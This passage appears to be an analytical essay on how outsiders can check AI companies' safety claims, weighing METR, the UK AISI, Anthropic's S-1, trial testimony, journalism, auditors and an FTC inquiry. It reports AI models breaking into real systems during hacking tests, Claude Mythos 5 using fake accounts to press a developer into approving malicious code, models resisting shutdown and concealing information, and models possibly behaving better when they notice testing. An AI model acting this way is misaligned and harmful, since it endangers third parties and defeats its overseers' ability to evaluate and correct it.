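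Another way to limit one company's influence is to study several at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has only the authority that Anthropic grants and can take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

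The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Staffing is a problem too. Six evaluators for 5,300 employees is one for roughly every 880, and they depend on those employees to tell them where to look. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and his dismissal won't have encouraged anyone to talk.

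The record so far doesn't show METR going easy on Anthropic, though social ties are a fair concern when choosing auditors. METR called the company's risk report far from adequate at a time when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic was happy to publish a review that agreed with its main conclusion, and that nobody has yet seen what it would do with one that disagreed.

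Financial ties may be a bigger concern with some of the other evaluators. Anthropic's own criteria exclude anyone who holds its shares or depends on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic has chosen SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and Accenture, a consultancy that also sells services built on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend much on Anthropic, but unlike METR, it benefits from Claude having a good reputation.

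#### What a company finds when it has to show someone else

Evaluators can also prompt a company to check its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in July and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

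Without METR's request, the public might still think there were three. No resignation has produced a correction of this kind.

### A government tester

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models. Companies give it access voluntarily, but it publishes its own findings. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was its normal practice then, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports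 that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, or it could come from newer models being more likely to notice that they are being tested, in which case it might disappear in real use. If only Anthropic had published, readers would have seen one interpretation and might not have known that informed people dispute it.

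AISI's independence is limited because it depends on companies for early access to models. It can observe how a model behaves in tests, but it learns little from them about how managers decide to release one.

### The S-1 as evidence

Anthropic wrote every word of its S-1, but American securities law makes the document better evidence than a press release. If a prospectus contains an important misstatement, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and banks are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

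Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, and its shares fell to $60 when the news came out. The law measures the loss from the offer price of $83 at most, so an investor who had paid $97 could recover $23 a share, not the full $37. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the offering, so it could owe investors around $22.5 billion if the misstatement caused the whole fall.

This makes the plain facts in the S-1 unusually trustworthy. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that models, "including our own, have exhibited" unexpected self-preserving behaviour, such as attempts to resist shutdown and to conceal information. The words "have exhibited" matter because a company risks a lawsuit if it warns that something "may" happen when it already has. But the passage doesn't describe the circumstances, and a model that resists shutdown in an artificial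 test is much less alarming than one that does so in real use. Anthropic had already published results of such tests in 2025.

Opinions carry less legal risk for the company than statements of fact. If it writes that it believes its safeguards are good, an investor generally has to show that it didn't believe this, or that it made the statement misleading by leaving out facts about the basis for the belief. Anthropic also chooses what to emphasize. Mowshowitz observes that it mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice, which avoids saying who would be responsible.

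Securities law protects investors, so a company may not have to disclose a fact that would frighten the public but not move the share price.

Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter by leaving its results out of the original filing. Mowshowitz thought this unrealistic, since the company had only 26 days after the quarter ended to prepare them. He expected the results to appear in the next amendment, and they did.

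### What came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can make public what a company would never disclose voluntarily. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit into a profit-making business, and the case put private messages, diary entries and sworn testimony on the public record. A jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late. Both sides chose their evidence for a dispute about money and control, so what it reveals about safety is partly accidental.

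Ilya Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors before the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. These complaints are mainly about honesty and management, whereas many outsiders had inferred that the board fired Altman because of a disagreement about safety. Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, then the company's technology chief, and Sutskever said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

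But concerns about honesty and safety overlapped. Murati testified at the trial that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board. Her sworn account closely matched what the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2025. The outsiders were partly right, because the directors did have a safety-related reason to distrust Altman, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they fired him to stop a dangerous model.

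The trial also supported some of what departing employees had said in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that year that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI until late 2024, described the same episode in court, though she did not think the model had been very dangerous. She also said the company had become more focused on products while she was there, which is close to Jan Leike's complaint. Her testimony about India is more useful because it concerns a specific event, while she and Leike may just have shared an opinion about the culture.

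Not everything hurt OpenAI. Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays that the board's safety committee had requested counted in its favour.

Anthropic has not been through a comparable trial, so outsiders know more about how OpenAI's leaders behaved in private. That difference alone is not evidence that Anthropic's leaders behaved better.

### Reporters who are let in

Kelsey Piper reported from inside Anthropic in October 2026, and Mowshowitz devoted a section of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* to her account. Her reporting was a good test of this kind of journalism because she had also revealed OpenAI's exit agreements while working at Vox in 2024.

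Her earlier story relied on documents and former employees, and OpenAI had no say in what she saw. On a visit, the company normally decides which people a reporter meets and which subjects are off limits, and staff who speak under their own names know that their managers will read the result. A reporter can still learn how people argue with one another, whether they answer awkward questions and how frightened they are, but she can't easily learn whether a monitoring system works, because she would need the records and the skill to read them.

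Even someone who has worked at Anthropic may know little about the company as a whole. Vendrov, the former junior employee, calls it a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets" and says he has very little idea what happened there overall, while he worked there or since. A visitor sees even less, and someone else has usually chosen what they see.

Anonymous sources, like those behind the Axios report in November, can say things the company doesn't want made public, but readers can't tell who they are or what they want. The most reliable journalism about these companies has generally combined such sources with documents.

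### What is coming

#### The accord's auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check them.

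An auditor can reliably establish whether a company does what it claims. One could count from OpenAI's records how often staff deal with urgent alerts within the company's 30-minute deadline, or check who approved each of Anthropic's releases. Outsiders have never had figures like these. But an auditor can only compare conduct with a standard, and if the standard is weak, a company can pass while its models remain dangerous. Cotra's point applies here too, since nobody yet knows what adequate control of a very capable model looks like.

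The accord is also voluntary, and the companies choose their auditors. Anthropic says the pledge lets companies work with "auditors or evaluators", so its existing arrangement with METR may already satisfy the pledge. The main thing to watch is whether the reports are published, because a report that only the company and the White House can read will not help anyone else.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

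The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has more power than any auditor. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had ordered both companies to hand over documents, reportedly on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, in an investigation that began in the summer. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

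The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare a company's public statements with its internal messages. Outsiders want this comparison most but can't make it. It might show, for example, whether Anthropic's staff already had doubts when the company told Congress that a configuration error explained the break-ins. Executives who lie to the FTC risk prosecution.

The public may see very little of this. The FTC must keep most of what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and it can close an investigation without explaining what it found. It is also examining whether companies deceived customers, which is a narrower question than whether AI is safe. A company that honestly told customers its product might kill everyone would not have deceived them. Politics may influence the inquiry, because the administration is fighting Anthropic in court over the supply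 chain label, but the subpoena to OpenAI suggests that the dispute is not the only reason for the inquiry.

### Which sources are hardest to shape?

This ranking starts with the sources a company can influence least. A low-ranked source can still contain a lot of information.

1. **Sworn testimony and documents obtained by force.** The company chooses neither the questions nor the documents, and witnesses who lie commit a crime. The FTC's evidence will belong here if the agency ever publishes it.
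2. **Government testers such as AISI.** A company can refuse to supply its next model, but it can't edit the findings on the last one.
3. **METR and other evaluators inside the company.** They write their own conclusions and see far more than AISI does. Anthropic can redact their evidence and end their access.
4. **The S-1.** Anthropic wrote it, but a false statement of fact could cost it billions of dollars. It has much more freedom over opinions and emphasis.
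5. **The accord's auditors.** The companies pick them, and the standards don't exist yet. Published findings would move them up.
6. **Access journalism.** The reporter controls the story, and the company controls much of what she sees.
7. **The company's own risk report.** Anthropic decides what goes in and what the public may read, and on monitoring, METR found that the full version looked worse.
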